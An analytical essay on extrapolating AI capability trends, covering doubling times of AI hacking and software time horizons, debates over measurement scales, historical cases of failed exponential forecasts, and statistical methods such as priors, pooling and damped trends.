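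The web browser Firefox is a more favourable case. Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, notes that its security fixes rose from 25 in January to 423 in April. They had already reached about 65 a month in February and March, when Claude Opus 4.6 was searching for flaws with new software around it. He concludes that the software and Mythos Preview each made a large difference. That seems right, so the rise from January to April, which implies a doubling time of 22 days, does not measure the models' capability alone. Each flaw can also be found only once, so a later fall in the number of fixes would not mean that the models had got worse.

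There is less evidence on attacks. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, September 2026) reported that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but that there was no sign yet of a comparable rise in attacks. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber agency, nevertheless thought the threat was starting to change. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, it judged that AI was highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors but unlikely to change their basic goals.

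The NCSC's other statements that autumn were also warnings rather than counts of attacks. In November, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) followed in December, in the same week as AISI's results on Zero Energy. It only weakly corroborates those results, because the NCSC had advised AISI on the range.

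None of this evidence gives a growth rate. The number of known attacks depends on how quickly criminals take up new tools, how well safeguards work and how many intrusions anybody notices. The lack of a visible rise in attacks by September was therefore poor evidence that Anthropic had exaggerated, and nobody can tell from the NCSC's warnings whether the doubling time is four months or eight. But the flaws that companies found and fixed make it hard to argue that the gains exist only on benchmarks.

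### Does capability have units?

Gregory Lewis argued in August 2026 that the question of how fast general capability is growing has no proper answer, because there is no scale on which to measure it. On a temperature scale, going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as going from 20 to 30. Test scores don't have equal steps like this. A pupil who gets six out of ten questions right is probably better at mathematics than one who gets four, but not 50% better.

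The same test results can look like steady or exponential progress, depending on the scale. Epoch AI's general index has risen in a roughly straight line since 2024, while METR's time horizons have risen exponentially. Yet both mostly reflect how many tasks the models get right. When METR recalculated the horizons in its own suite from each model's overall score, the results were usually within 25% of the originals. A time horizon is therefore close to a test score converted to a scale on which every few additional percentage points multiply the minutes by the same factor.

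If capability were proportional to the time horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5's five hours to Claude Opus 4.6's 12 would be a greater advance than everything from the first computer to Claude Opus 4.5, which is an odd conclusion. Lewis suspects that horizons grow exponentially partly because the time a person needs rises steeply as a task approaches the limit of their ability. A doctoral student may solve in an hour a problem that would take another educated adult weeks, but few people would call the student hundreds of times more capable.

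He also questions the apparent acceleration in 2024. Around the time reasoning models arrived, test designers introduced many new benchmarks for mathematics, programming and long chains of reasoning. If these separate the newer models more sharply than the older benchmarks did, progress would seem to speed up on any index that includes them. METR's suite combines very short tasks with longer ones, which could have a similar effect. The accelerations in METR's horizons and Epoch AI's index would then both be the same artefact of combining different kinds of tests.

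The best reply is that forecasters rarely need to know how capable a model is in general. A water company, for example, wants to know when models will be able to carry out a hacking task that takes an expert 40 hours, and that date doesn't depend on the units used to chart progress. The human time also matters because it is labour that an attacker no longer has to pay for.

The scale still matters for extrapolation. Suppose a horizon has risen from two hours to four in the past four months. If it keeps doubling at that rate, it will reach 16 hours in eight months. If it keeps gaining two hours every four months, it will take two years to get there. By Lewis's argument, we can't choose between these forecasts by saying that capability "is" exponential. But METR's data since 2019 can help us choose, because an exponential fits them much better than a straight line in minutes does. This is a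 reason to use the logarithm of the horizon for forecasting, whether or not it measures anything deeper.

The reply does not make doubling times comparable across different kinds of work. A doubling time of 2.7 months for office tasks and 4.7 months for hacking does not mean that AI is improving faster at office tasks, because a doubling in office tasks takes a much smaller improvement in the success rate than a doubling in hacking.

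## How have earlier extrapolations of fast growth turned out?

Steady doubling is a straight line on a logarithmic plot, so it is easy to extrapolate. Forecasters in telecommunications, epidemiology and demography have extended equally steep lines, and AI now has a short forecasting record of its own. Some of these forecasts were far too high and others far too low. They are not a random sample, because people remember spectacular errors and forget forecasts that came true. The cases can show how extrapolations fail, but estimating how often they fail would take large statistical studies.

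### Internet traffic and the 100-day myth

In the late 1990s, much of the telecommunications industry believed that internet traffic was doubling every three or four months. A popular version put the doubling time at 100 days, which means almost 13-fold growth a year. In a later summary for a network operators' mailing list, Andrew Odlyzko, who studied the claim at AT&T Labs, connected that version with WorldCom and its internet subsidiary UUNet. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* quotes Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, who wrote that data traffic in 1999 "was doubling every 90 days". In his slides *Internet traffic growth*, Odlyzko complains that nobody ever offered hard data for such claims.

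Coffman and Odlyzko (2001), in *Growth of the Internet*, collected the data. Their figures for US backbone networks, the main long-distance links, give these doubling times:

| December | Terabytes per month | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.0 | – |
| 1994 | 16.3 | 12 months |
| 1996 | 1,500 | 3.7 months |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 11 to 13 months |

The claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days was true only in 1995 and 1996, when the internet first reached the general public. Before and after that, traffic doubled about once a year. Someone who extended the 100-day trend from December 1996 to December 2000 would have predicted about 37 million terabytes a month, more than a thousand times the real figure. Coffman and Odlyzko did a similar calculation starting from 1994, assuming that traffic doubled every three months. At that rate, every American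 internet user would have had to receive about five megabits per second, day and night, by the end of 2000.

The error lasted because hardly anyone checked. In 1998 the British academic network JANET doubled the capacity of its link to the United States, and JANET reported in a press release that afternoon usage soon exceeded 80 of the 90 available megabits per second. JANET's own daily statistics show that traffic rose by less than a third, although the press release gave the impression that it had doubled too. Meanwhile, companies kept building networks for demand that did not exist, and the industry crashed in 2000 when investors realized this.

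Coffman and Odlyzko describe an older case in which fast growth also slowed. The number of modems in the United States grew by about 60% a year from 1965 to 1970. If that rate had continued, there would have been 200 billion modems by the end of 2000. Forecasters around 1970 instead projected growth of 25% to 30% a year, and growth in the 1970s seems to have matched this.

### Computing power: right about the past, wrong about the future

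In 2018, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimated that the computing power used to train prominent AI systems had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017. Based on 15 systems, it put the doubling time at 3.4 months. OpenAI made no firm forecast, but it expected costs to limit the trend eventually. It thought growth could continue for several more years and that "it'd be a mistake to be confident" it would stop soon.

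The computing power used in the largest AI training runs had been doubling every 3.4 months, but growth slowed almost immediately after AlphaGo Zero. GPT-3, the largest training run of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much computing power as AlphaGo Zero had two and a half years earlier. If the doubling had continued at the same rate, it would have used about 450 times as much.

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, looked for the reason with a much larger set of 123 systems. They fitted several periods separately:

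| Systems | Period | Number | Doubling time in months (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | September 2012 to December 2017 | 31 | 3.7 (2.8–6.2) |
| All | September 2012 to February 2022 | 93 | 5.7 (4.9–6.8) |
| Largest only | September 2015 to December 2017 | 7 | 3.0 (2.1–3.5) |
| Largest only | December 2017 to February 2022 | 15 | 8.7 (5.4–14.6) |

OpenAI had therefore measured growth in its own period about right. But according to Sevilla and colleagues, it had mixed two groups of systems. In late 2015 a few large companies began training systems with 10 to 100 times the usual computing power, while the rest of the field continued as before. This jump near the end of the period made the whole trend line steeper. The explanation is plausible but uncertain, because Sevilla and colleagues picked out the largest systems by eye, then chose a threshold that reproduced their choice, and they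 say they are not confident that the two groups are distinct.

A trend fitted to a handful of AI models can look precise and still predict later growth badly. The seven largest systems lay very close to a straight line, with an R² of 0.95, and the 95% range for their doubling time was narrow. Over the next four years, the doubling time was nearly three times as long, and the two ranges do not overlap.

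People who concluded that growth had stalled were wrong as well. The analyst Lyzhov estimated a doubling time of more than two years for 2018 to 2020, which would have meant roughly eightfold growth between 2020 and 2026. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that growth for leading language models has been about 10,000-fold since 2020, a doubling every 5.2 months. The estimate by Sevilla and colleagues has held up best, although Epoch AI counts a narrower group of models.

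The difference between 3.4 and 5.2 months may look small, but over five years it amounts to a 70-fold difference in computing power.

### Ebola: a forecast that assumed nobody would act

In September 2014, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, by Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues. The paper used case reports up to late August, when cases were doubling every 15 to 20 days in Liberia and every 30 to 40 days in Sierra Leone. It projected that if nothing changed, the two countries would have about 550,000 reported cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million including unreported cases.

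According to *Managing emerging transnational public health security threats*, the two countries reported 24,799 cases in the whole epidemic, up to March 2016. The projection of reported cases was more than 20 times too high.

The same model had done well over short periods. About two weeks after its data ended, its projection was 8.8% too high for Liberia and 7.6% too low for Sierra Leone. But going from roughly 4,000 cases in mid-September to 550,000 in January takes seven doublings, and Meltzer and colleagues themselves suggested that projections should perhaps not go beyond about three months.

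They also never expected the large number to come true. They published it to show what could happen if governments did not act, alongside a scenario in which the epidemic nearly ended by January if about 70% of patients were isolated. Governments did act, and Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues report in *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response* that ten countries had supplied about $2.2 billion in aid by March 2015. They credit the projections with helping to prompt this response. They also cite an estimate that treatment centres, isolation in the community and safe burials had prevented about 9,100 cases by the end of October, and those cases would have led to others.

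It is therefore unfair to call the CDC's projection a simple failure, since nobody can observe the epidemic that would have happened without help. But Chretien and colleagues reviewed 66 modelling studies in *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* and found that most forecasts also predicted many more cases than occurred. Modellers probably underestimated how much people would change their behaviour once the danger was obvious.

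Similarly, we can't forecast successful AI attacks from the doubling time of models' hacking capabilities alone, because defenders will also respond.

### The population curve that reached infinity in November 2026

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Unlike an exponential curve, which never becomes infinite, theirs reached infinity late in 2026, with a stated margin of five and a half years. They jokingly chose Friday, 13 November, von Foerster's birthday, as the day. TIME reported that he did not really believe the population would become infinite.

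The mathematics is simple, and it matters for AI because some forecasters expect time horizons to behave this way. In exponential growth, a population *N* grows by the same percentage every year:

d*N*/d*t* = *r* · *N*

Von Foerster suggested that people who communicate and cooperate can support faster growth the more of them there are. If the percentage itself is proportional to the population, then

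d*N*/d*t* = *N*² / *C*

where *C* is a constant. The solution is a hyperbola:

*N* = *C* / (*D* − *t*)

Here *D* is the date at which the denominator reaches zero and the population becomes infinite. Each doubling takes half the time left before *D*. With 64 years left, the next doubling takes 32 years, the one after it 16, then eight, so infinitely many doublings fit into the 64 years. Von Foerster's best fit had an exponent of 0.99 on the denominator, so the simple version, with an exponent of one, is nearly identical.

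Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, recommends plotting 1/*N* instead of the population *N*. Hyperbolic growth then appears as a straight line that reaches zero at *D*, the date when the hyperbola becomes infinite, and departures from it are easy to see. Using modern data, he finds that the hyperbola fits growth only from about 1700, and that growth followed a slower pattern before then. His line reaches zero in 2030, close to the date predicted in 1960. After 2000, the data points bend away from the line, so 1/*N* never reaches zero.

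Accounts differ on when the population left the original curve. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the growing divergence to the late 1970s. But a 1987 item in *Science*, which Stuart Umpleby's website lists among the replies, was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* also notes that the population was still ahead of the curve in 1994.

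Part of the disagreement is probably over whether to compare population levels or growth rates. In 1994, with 33 years to go, the curve implied growth of 3% a year. If the population was then at the curve's value of 5.6 billion, it grew by only about 1.2% a year on average until mid-2023, when it stood at 8.06 billion. By then the curve was at 54 billion. Because the real population had started above the curve, its level still seemed consistent with the curve for years after its growth rate had fallen below the curve's.

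The extrapolation failed because families began having fewer children, so more people no longer meant faster growth. No one could have predicted this from the 24 data points alone, and the close fit over nearly two thousand years made the extrapolation seem more reliable than it was.

A hyperbola is less absurd for AI time horizons than it was for population. The Earth can't hold infinitely many people, but an AI that matched experts at everything would have no limit on its time horizon. The date at which the curve reaches infinity is still no easier to estimate.

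### COVID-19 in Wuhan: growth that was faster than it looked

The first estimates understated how quickly COVID-19 was spreading in Wuhan. *A Systematic Review of COVID-19 Epidemiology Based on Current Evidence* found three published studies, which put the doubling time at 6.4 to 7.4 days. Two preprints estimated 2.9 to 4.6 days. Sanche, Lin and colleagues (2020) then estimated 2.3 to 3.3 days in *High Contagiousness and Rapid Spread of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2*, using travel data and detailed case reports from across China.

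Shortening the doubling time from 6.5 days to 2.8 days raises growth over a month from 25-fold to almost 1,700-fold. Sanche and colleagues also estimated that each patient infects 5.7 people if nobody takes precautions, up from an earlier estimate of 2.2 to 2.7. At the higher estimate, a government would have to prevent about 82% of infections to stop the spread, rather than 55% to 63%.

The correct figure was hard to find because the early data were poor. Estimates of infections in Wuhan in late January ranged from 12,400 to more than 75,000, and the number of reported cases depended on testing as well as on infections. *Doubling Time of the COVID-19 Epidemic by Province, China* gives 2.5 days for Hubei, the province around Wuhan, with a 95% range of only 2.4 to 2.6 days. But its data begin on 20 January 2020, when nationwide reporting started. If the share of cases reported rose after that,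 the doubling time would look too short, and the range does not account for this.

Doubling times in the provinces also lengthened between 20 January and 9 February, so growth was slowing while researchers were still correcting their estimate of the early rate. A later review, *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters*, found 11 studies that estimated doubling times between 2.3 and 7.4 days for different places and periods, and anyone forecasting the next month had to choose among them.

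### AI forecasts have mostly been too slow

METR's seven-month doubling time is the best-known AI trend, and the models released since its publication have outrun it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025. Extending METR's long-run rate of one doubling every 207 days from there gives the expected values below, next to the horizons that METR went on to measure and, for GPT-6 Astra, the one that Faisal reported:

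| Model | Release | Expected horizon | Measured or reported | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1 h 42 min | 2 h 17 min | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2 h 27 min | 4 h 49 min | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3 h 11 min | 12 h | 3.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about 7 h | about 40 h | about 6 |

The measurements come from different task suites, and the last two are especially uncertain, but the gap has grown with every model in the table. A single jump followed by growth at the old rate would have produced a constant gap, so the long-run rate was probably too slow. AISI similarly shortened its estimated doubling time for hacking from eight months to 4.7 within three months.

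Ajeya Cotra's forecast went out of date even more quickly. On 14 January 2026, she predicted that the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. As she explains in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record with about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by December. She went above the trend because growth might have sped up.

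Within weeks of Cotra's forecast, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, half her median of 24 hours. She did not take the estimate literally because its uncertainty interval was very wide, but she no longer found it plausible that models would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months. Her new guess was a time horizon of more than 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

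The top of Cotra's range was too low. Starting from five hours in November 2025, a horizon of 15 hours at the end of 2026 implies a doubling time of 8.3 months, 24 hours implies 5.8 months, and 40 hours, her 80th percentile, implies 4.4 months. METR's estimate for models since 2023, published that same January, was 4.3 months. Her 80th percentile therefore roughly matched the recent trend, leaving only a 20% chance of faster growth.

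If Faisal's figure for GPT-6 Astra is right, the frontier reached her 80th percentile more than three months early. Her replacement forecast may turn out slightly too high. If the horizon was 40 hours in September and doubles every 3.6 months, it would be about 80 hours by the end of December. People can easily overcorrect after one strong model surprises them.

The hacking forecast that accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely fast AI progress, has done better so far. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, predicted a "hacking horizon", the length of task at which the best AI succeeds half the time, measured by how long a team of five top professionals would need:

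| Date | Forecast horizon | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 10 minutes | – |
| December 2025 | 50 minutes | 5.2 months |
| December 2026 | 5 hours | 4.6 months |
| April 2027 | 24 hours | 1.8 months |
| August 2027 | 400 hours | 1 month |
| December 2027 | 200,000 hours | 2 weeks |

The forecast lengths are hard to check because nobody else times teams of five. Dean converts them to single-person work by multiplying by five, which gives about four hours for December 2025 and 25 hours for December 2026. Lyptus measured about three hours in early 2026, or 10.5 hours for one model with a larger token budget. In April, Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's 20-hour network attack in three of ten attempts. These results roughly match the forecast. But Dean also assumes that real hacking is much harder than contest exercises, so an AI that could solve every 25-hour exercise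 would have a horizon of only five hours. If the same discount applies to Lyptus's tasks, the models were behind the forecast.

Growth rates are easier to compare because constant conversion factors do not affect them. Dean's doubling times for 2025 and 2026 are close to AISI's 4.7 months and somewhat shorter than Lyptus's 5.7. Dean also predicted that the best AI would score 80% on the CyBench exercises in December 2025, and the best public score that November was 82%. This was clearly a good forecast, although the two figures are not quite comparable because the forecast was for companies' internal models with ten tries per task.

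This success is little evidence for the second half of the table. Up to the end of 2026, Dean mostly extended existing CyBench results. The later values depend on the assumption that AI will speed up AI research fivefold by April 2027 and a thousandfold by December. An ordinary exponential with a doubling time of 4.6 months would have fitted the first two years equally well. The first real test will come in April 2027, when that exponential gives a horizon of about nine hours and Dean's table gives 24.

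### What the lasting trends had in common

A long record ought to make a trend more trustworthy. These cases support that idea only weakly:

| Trend | Length of record | Doublings in the record | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| World population, 1960 curve | 1,958 years | about 5 | growth fell far below the curve |
| Training compute before 2010 | 58 years | 33 | doubling time fell from 21 months to about 6 |
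| METR's time horizons | 6 years | about 11 | doubling time fell from 7 months to about 4 |
| Training compute, 2012 to 2017 | 5 years | 18 | doubling time rose from 3.4 months to 5 or 6 |
| Internet traffic, 1995 and 1996 | 2 years | 6.5 | doubling time rose from 3.7 months to about a year |

A trend that had held for 33 doublings over 58 years still broke, in that case into a lasting acceleration. But a long record does give forecasters an older rate to fall back on. After its spurt, internet traffic returned to the yearly doubling of the early 1990s, so a forecaster who gave that rate some weight in 1996 would have done much better than one who used only the latest two years. Giving the older rate some weight in 2012, however, would have produced a forecast of computing power that was much too low. The faster growth in AI time horizons since 2024 has lasted only slightly longer than the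 internet's spurt did, so we can't yet tell from its duration which case it resembles.

Stable units made errors easier to find. A byte meant the same in 1990 and 2000, so Coffman and Odlyzko could refute the 100-day claim with simple arithmetic. Sevilla and colleagues could recalculate OpenAI's trend because both groups counted arithmetic operations, which OpenAI aimed to estimate to within a factor of two or three. Reported infections are a less stable unit. Hours of human work are less stable still when the tasks, token budgets and timing methods keep changing, so a time horizon trend could break months before anyone was sure of it.

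The most useful question is what drives the growth and how much further it can go. Some of the steadiest trends were slow and had drivers that could continue. Coffman and Odlyzko calculate that the number of letters and parcels delivered in the United States grew more than 50,000-fold between 1800 and 2000, at only 5.6% a year. Fast growth usually depends on something that runs out. The internet's spurt depended on people coming online for the first time, which each person could do only once, and an epidemic spreads through people who are neither immune nor careful.

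Computing power is the main measurable driver of AI progress. According to Epoch AI, the cost of training a leading model rises 3.5-fold a year, while a dollar spent on AI chips buys 1.49 times as much performance as it did the year before. Together, these imply that training compute grows 5.2-fold a year, close to the measured fivefold growth. Higher spending therefore accounts for over three quarters of the growth on a logarithmic scale. If budgets stopped rising, training compute would double only every 1.7 years, about the pace before 2010.

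No budget can grow 3.5-fold a year for long, because after ten years it would be more than 270,000 times larger. Epoch AI still expects the trends behind training compute to continue until 2030. Time horizons also depend on better training methods, so they might not slow as much as spending. Growth in spending can support a forecast for the next year or two, but a forecast for the mid-2030s would need to rest on a different driver.

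## How should one forecast from only a few data points?

Forecasters with only six or seven frontier models can do better than extending the fitted line by bringing in outside information, widening their uncertainty ranges for later dates, and testing their method on data that was not used to fit it. Most of the evidence for these steps comes from older technologies and business data, and some of it applies poorly to AI.

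### Start with what was already known

A prior describes which values seemed plausible before the new data arrived. It works best on growth rates because their errors are roughly symmetrical, unlike errors in doubling times.

Suppose that a forecaster in early 2026 expected hacking horizons to grow about as fast as METR's long-run software trend. That is one doubling every seven months, or 0.143 doublings per month. Hacking might differ from software, so the forecaster adds a standard deviation of 0.04, which allows doubling times from 4.5 to about 15 months. Then AISI's estimate of 4.7 months arrives, or 0.213 doublings per month. AISI published no standard error, so we can borrow 0.04 from the invented six-model example. The usual way to combine the two is to weight each by one over its squared standard error:

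combined rate = (prior / *s*₀² + estimate / *s*²) / (1 / *s*₀² + 1 / *s*²)

combined standard error = 1 / √(1 / *s*₀² + 1 / *s*²)

Here *s*₀ is the standard deviation of the prior and *s* is the standard error of the new estimate. The two are equal, so the combined rate is halfway between the prior and the new estimate, at 0.178 doublings per month, with a standard error of 0.028. This gives a doubling time of 5.6 months, with a 95% range of 4.3 to 8.2. The central forecast for growth over two years falls from 34-fold to 19-fold. If data from more models had cut the standard error of the new estimate to 0.02, the new estimate would get four times the weight of the prior, and the doubling time would be 5.0 months.

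The width of the prior matters as much as its centre. METR's interval for its long-run trend, 5.5 to 7.9 months, corresponds to a standard deviation of only 0.014 doublings per month. A forecaster who used that standard deviation would get a doubling time of 6.6 months and almost ignore the hacking results. This is too narrow a prior, because METR's interval covers uncertainty about the average pace in software from 2019 to 2025, not how much the pace varies between periods and kinds of work. METR's growth rates for windows starting in 2019 and 2023 differ by almost 0.08, so a standard deviation of 0.04 is not too cautious.

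A prior can come from earlier periods, other kinds of work, other technologies or the growth of inputs such as computing power. It must not come from the data it will be combined with. AISI's 4.2-month estimate for software is a poor prior for hacking because it covers the same period and many of the same models. If those models happened to be unusually strong, both estimates would be too fast, and combining them would keep the error while making the result look more certain. In the extreme case, using the 4.7-month estimate as its own prior would cut the standard error from 0.040 to 0.028 without any new observations.

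A good objection to using a long-run trend at all comes from Gardner (2015), who writes in *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend* that he knows of no evidence for pulling a short-term trend towards the long-term one. He points out that a lasting change first looks like a short-term departure. AI since 2024 seems to be such a case, and the 5.6-month estimate would probably have been too slow. A forecaster repeating the exercise in December 2026 should no longer centre the prior on seven months.

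### Pooling several kinds of work

Hierarchical models estimate the prior from the data by fitting several domains together. They assume that each domain has its own growth rate and that these rates scatter around a common average. They estimate the average, the scatter and every domain's rate at once.

Suppose three domains have estimated doubling times of 4, 5 and 10 months, and each growth rate has a standard error of 0.04 doublings per month. The rates vary more than those errors can explain, and by a simple calculation about 73% of their variance comes from real differences. Each rate is therefore moved 27% of the way towards the average, which changes the doubling times to 4.3, 5.1 and 8.1 months. If errors could explain all of the variation, every domain would get the average rate, which is a doubling time of 5.5 months.

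Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, used this approach to study forecasting errors for 62 technologies. They described the variation between technologies with three parameters, rather than the 124 needed to give each technology its own two adjustments.

Pooling is harder in AI. A pooled fit has to allow for the same models appearing in more than one domain. Three or four domains are too few to give a good estimate of how much growth rates vary in general. A forecaster also has to decide which domains belong together. For example, pulling Tesla's 20-month doubling time for self-driving towards the software trend would make sense only if the two had something important in common.

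### Widen the range with distance

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, offer a simple formula for how forecast errors grow. They treat progress as a random walk with drift:

*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + *μ* + noise

Here *y* is the logarithm of the quantity, which in their data is a technology's cost, and *μ* is its average change per period. With an ordinary trend line, the value after an unusually good year should be back near the line. In a random walk, a good year permanently shifts the level, so the forecast starts from the latest value and the effects of surprises accumulate.

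The estimated drift is simply the total change divided by the number of periods, *m*. If *K* is the typical size of the noise in one period, the variance of the error *τ* periods ahead is

error variance = *K*² · (*τ* + *τ*² / *m*)

The first term comes from future surprises, and the second from having estimated the drift imperfectly. With six past periods:

| Periods ahead | Future surprises | Error in the drift | Total, in units of *K*² | Typical error, in units of *K* |
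|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.7 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 8 | 10.7 | 18.7 | 4.3 |

Forecasting eight periods ahead instead of two makes the typical error 2.6 times as large. Most of the uncertainty at two periods comes from surprises, but at eight most of it comes from error in the estimated drift, which is larger when the record is short.

We can apply this to AI using three-month periods, a doubling time of 4.7 months and a *K* of 0.3 doublings, an invented value. Six months ahead, the central forecast is 2.4-fold growth, with a 95% range from no growth to 5.8-fold. Two years ahead, it is 34-fold, with a 95% range from 3.4-fold to about 350-fold. These ranges use Student's *t* distribution, which is wider than the normal distribution, because six changes are also too few to estimate *K* precisely.

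Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting, which means forecasting from the data available at some past date and checking the result. They made more than 6,000 such forecasts for 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. Each forecast used only five yearly changes and looked up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the length of the forecast, as expected, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicts, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Doubling the error variance would widen the two-year range for AI to between 1.3-fold and 900-fold.

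Even that range may be too narrow. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies are more erratic. The fastest in their data was DNA sequencing, whose cost halved about every ten months, with yearly noise of about 1.2 halvings. The *K* in the AI example amounts to yearly noise of only 0.6 doublings, even though the AI trend is twice as fast.

Two of their findings need care when applied to AI. Forecasts improved as they used more history, up to 16 years, the longest window they tested in detail. This is expected if growth rates are stable, and they note that shorter windows can be better when rates change, as METR's apparently did. Starting from the latest value is also risky when that value is badly measured. A forecast that starts from METR's 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 includes all the error in that estimate. Nagy and colleagues started from the fitted line instead, and report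 that this made their errors more stable. For AI, it seems sensible to start between the line and the newest measurement, closer to the line when the measurement is poor.

### Prefer simple laws

Nagy and colleagues used hindcasting to compare six formulas for how costs fall, including two well-known ones. In the general form of Moore's law, costs fall by a fixed percentage each year. In Wright's law, which dates from a 1936 study of aircraft, they fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. Wright's law predicted costs best, with Moore's law close behind.

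A formula that combined the two fitted the past well but predicted so erratically that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. Another formula with an extra parameter did worse at long range. The differences between technologies were about ten times larger than the small differences between the remaining formulas. Somebody with seven data points will therefore usually gain more from giving a range that reflects the uncertainty than from using a more sophisticated curve.

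That advice has a limit, because these technologies had 10 to 39 years of yearly data and most had nothing like the bend in METR's trend around 2024. The curve that did best in Epoch AI's tests had four parameters, two for reasoning models and two for the rest, even though the first fits had only four or five data points. An extra parameter can be worth having, but only if it improves predictions of models left out of the fit.

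### Should forecasters assume a slowdown?

Many forecasters outside AI would flatten the line. The standard method is the damped trend, which Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, developed while Gardner worked on forecasting demand for US Navy spare parts. Each period's growth is a fixed fraction *φ* of the growth in the period before:

forecast *n* periods ahead = latest level + (*φ* + *φ*² + … + *φⁿ*) · latest growth per period

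With *φ* equal to 1, the forecast is an ordinary straight line. A damping factor slightly below 1 looks mild, but it is a strong assumption about the long run. For a time horizon that doubles every 4.7 months, damping the trend in its logarithm with *φ* at 0.9 per quarter reduces growth over two years from 34-fold to just under tenfold, and the horizon can never exceed 54 times its present value.

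The evidence for damping comes largely from the M competitions, which test forecasting methods on the withheld final part of many real data series. On the 1,001 series from the 1982 contest, Gardner and McKenzie found that damping made little difference one step ahead, with an average error of 8.3% against 8.7% for a straight line. Eighteen steps ahead, it cut the error from 24.8% to 21.7%. Gardner reports that in the 3,003 series of a later contest, the best fit included some damping 84% of the time.

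This probably doesn't carry over to AI. The series were mostly business and economic data, many of them monthly or quarterly, with erratic trends. In a subset of 111 series that Gardner and McKenzie examined by type, most of the yearly ones had a strong trend. Only about a fifth of those needed damping, and average accuracy was about the same with or without it. AI horizons look much more like those yearly series. Gardner himself warns that damping a strong trend may make the growth forecast too low.

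A rough test on past data supports the warning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of one hour in February 2025. Doubling every 4.7 months from there gives a forecast of 5.9 hours a year later, and damping the trend with *φ* at 0.9 lowers that to 3.9 hours. METR then measured 12 hours. In Epoch AI's tests, even straight-line forecasts were usually too low, so damped ones would presumably have done worse.

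But we can't tell from the past two years what will happen over the next ten. Gardner cites Steven Schnaars, who reviewed 30 years of published forecasts for new products and technologies and found that the largest errors came from extrapolating accelerating growth. We see little reason to damp an AI trend when forecasting the next year. A forecast that reaches into the 2030s must include some probability of a slowdown, justified by a specific reason, such as spending that can't keep rising at the same rate.

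### Average the forecasts, but keep the disagreement

The contests' other main lesson is to combine methods. *The M4 Competition* (2018) reports that in the fourth contest, which used 100,000 series, 12 of the 17 most accurate entries were combinations of mostly statistical methods. The two most accurate entries also got their 95% prediction intervals about right. University of Nicosia's *The M-Competitions and their far-reaching contributions to the theory and practice* explains that the organisers knew of no earlier method that had done so, and that other methods had underestimated the uncertainty considerably.

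Averaging forecasts from different methods helps when the methods make different errors. It probably transfers to AI capabilities better than damping does, because it doesn't assume that growth slows. But averaging can't remove errors that every method shares, such as those caused by a bad measurement of the newest model.

Averaging forecasts can also hide the most useful information, which is how widely they differ. The three curves compared earlier fit the past almost equally well but gave two-year growth of 110-fold, 34-fold and 8-fold. Their average on a logarithmic scale is 31-fold, barely different from the plain exponential. A planner needs to know that 8 and 110 are both possible, so it is better to give each curve a probability and combine their full ranges.

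Forecasters should publish the weights they give to each curve, because those weights can change the forecast date by years. According to Moss in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, someone who gives equal weight to two accelerating curves and none to the others should expect an 80% horizon of 125 years by about April 2031. Using a straight line for ability puts the date more than a year later.

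### Publish the forecast, then score it

A close fit to old data is weak evidence that a method can forecast. Ge and colleagues fitted their sigmoid to all 15 of their models, which left none to test it on. Nguyen and Fithian did test their curves on unseen data, but they held back tasks rather than models, and their calculation doesn't use release dates. Their results support their estimated horizons but cannot show which trend line predicts the next release. Testing that requires data from models released later than those used for the fit.

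In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested six forecasting methods on 38 models. They split the models into four groups by release date and predicted each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups. The best method extended the trend in a single score for general ability, distilled from several benchmarks, and then converted that into a score on the target benchmark. Its typical error for frontier models was 8.2 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for extending the benchmark scores directly.

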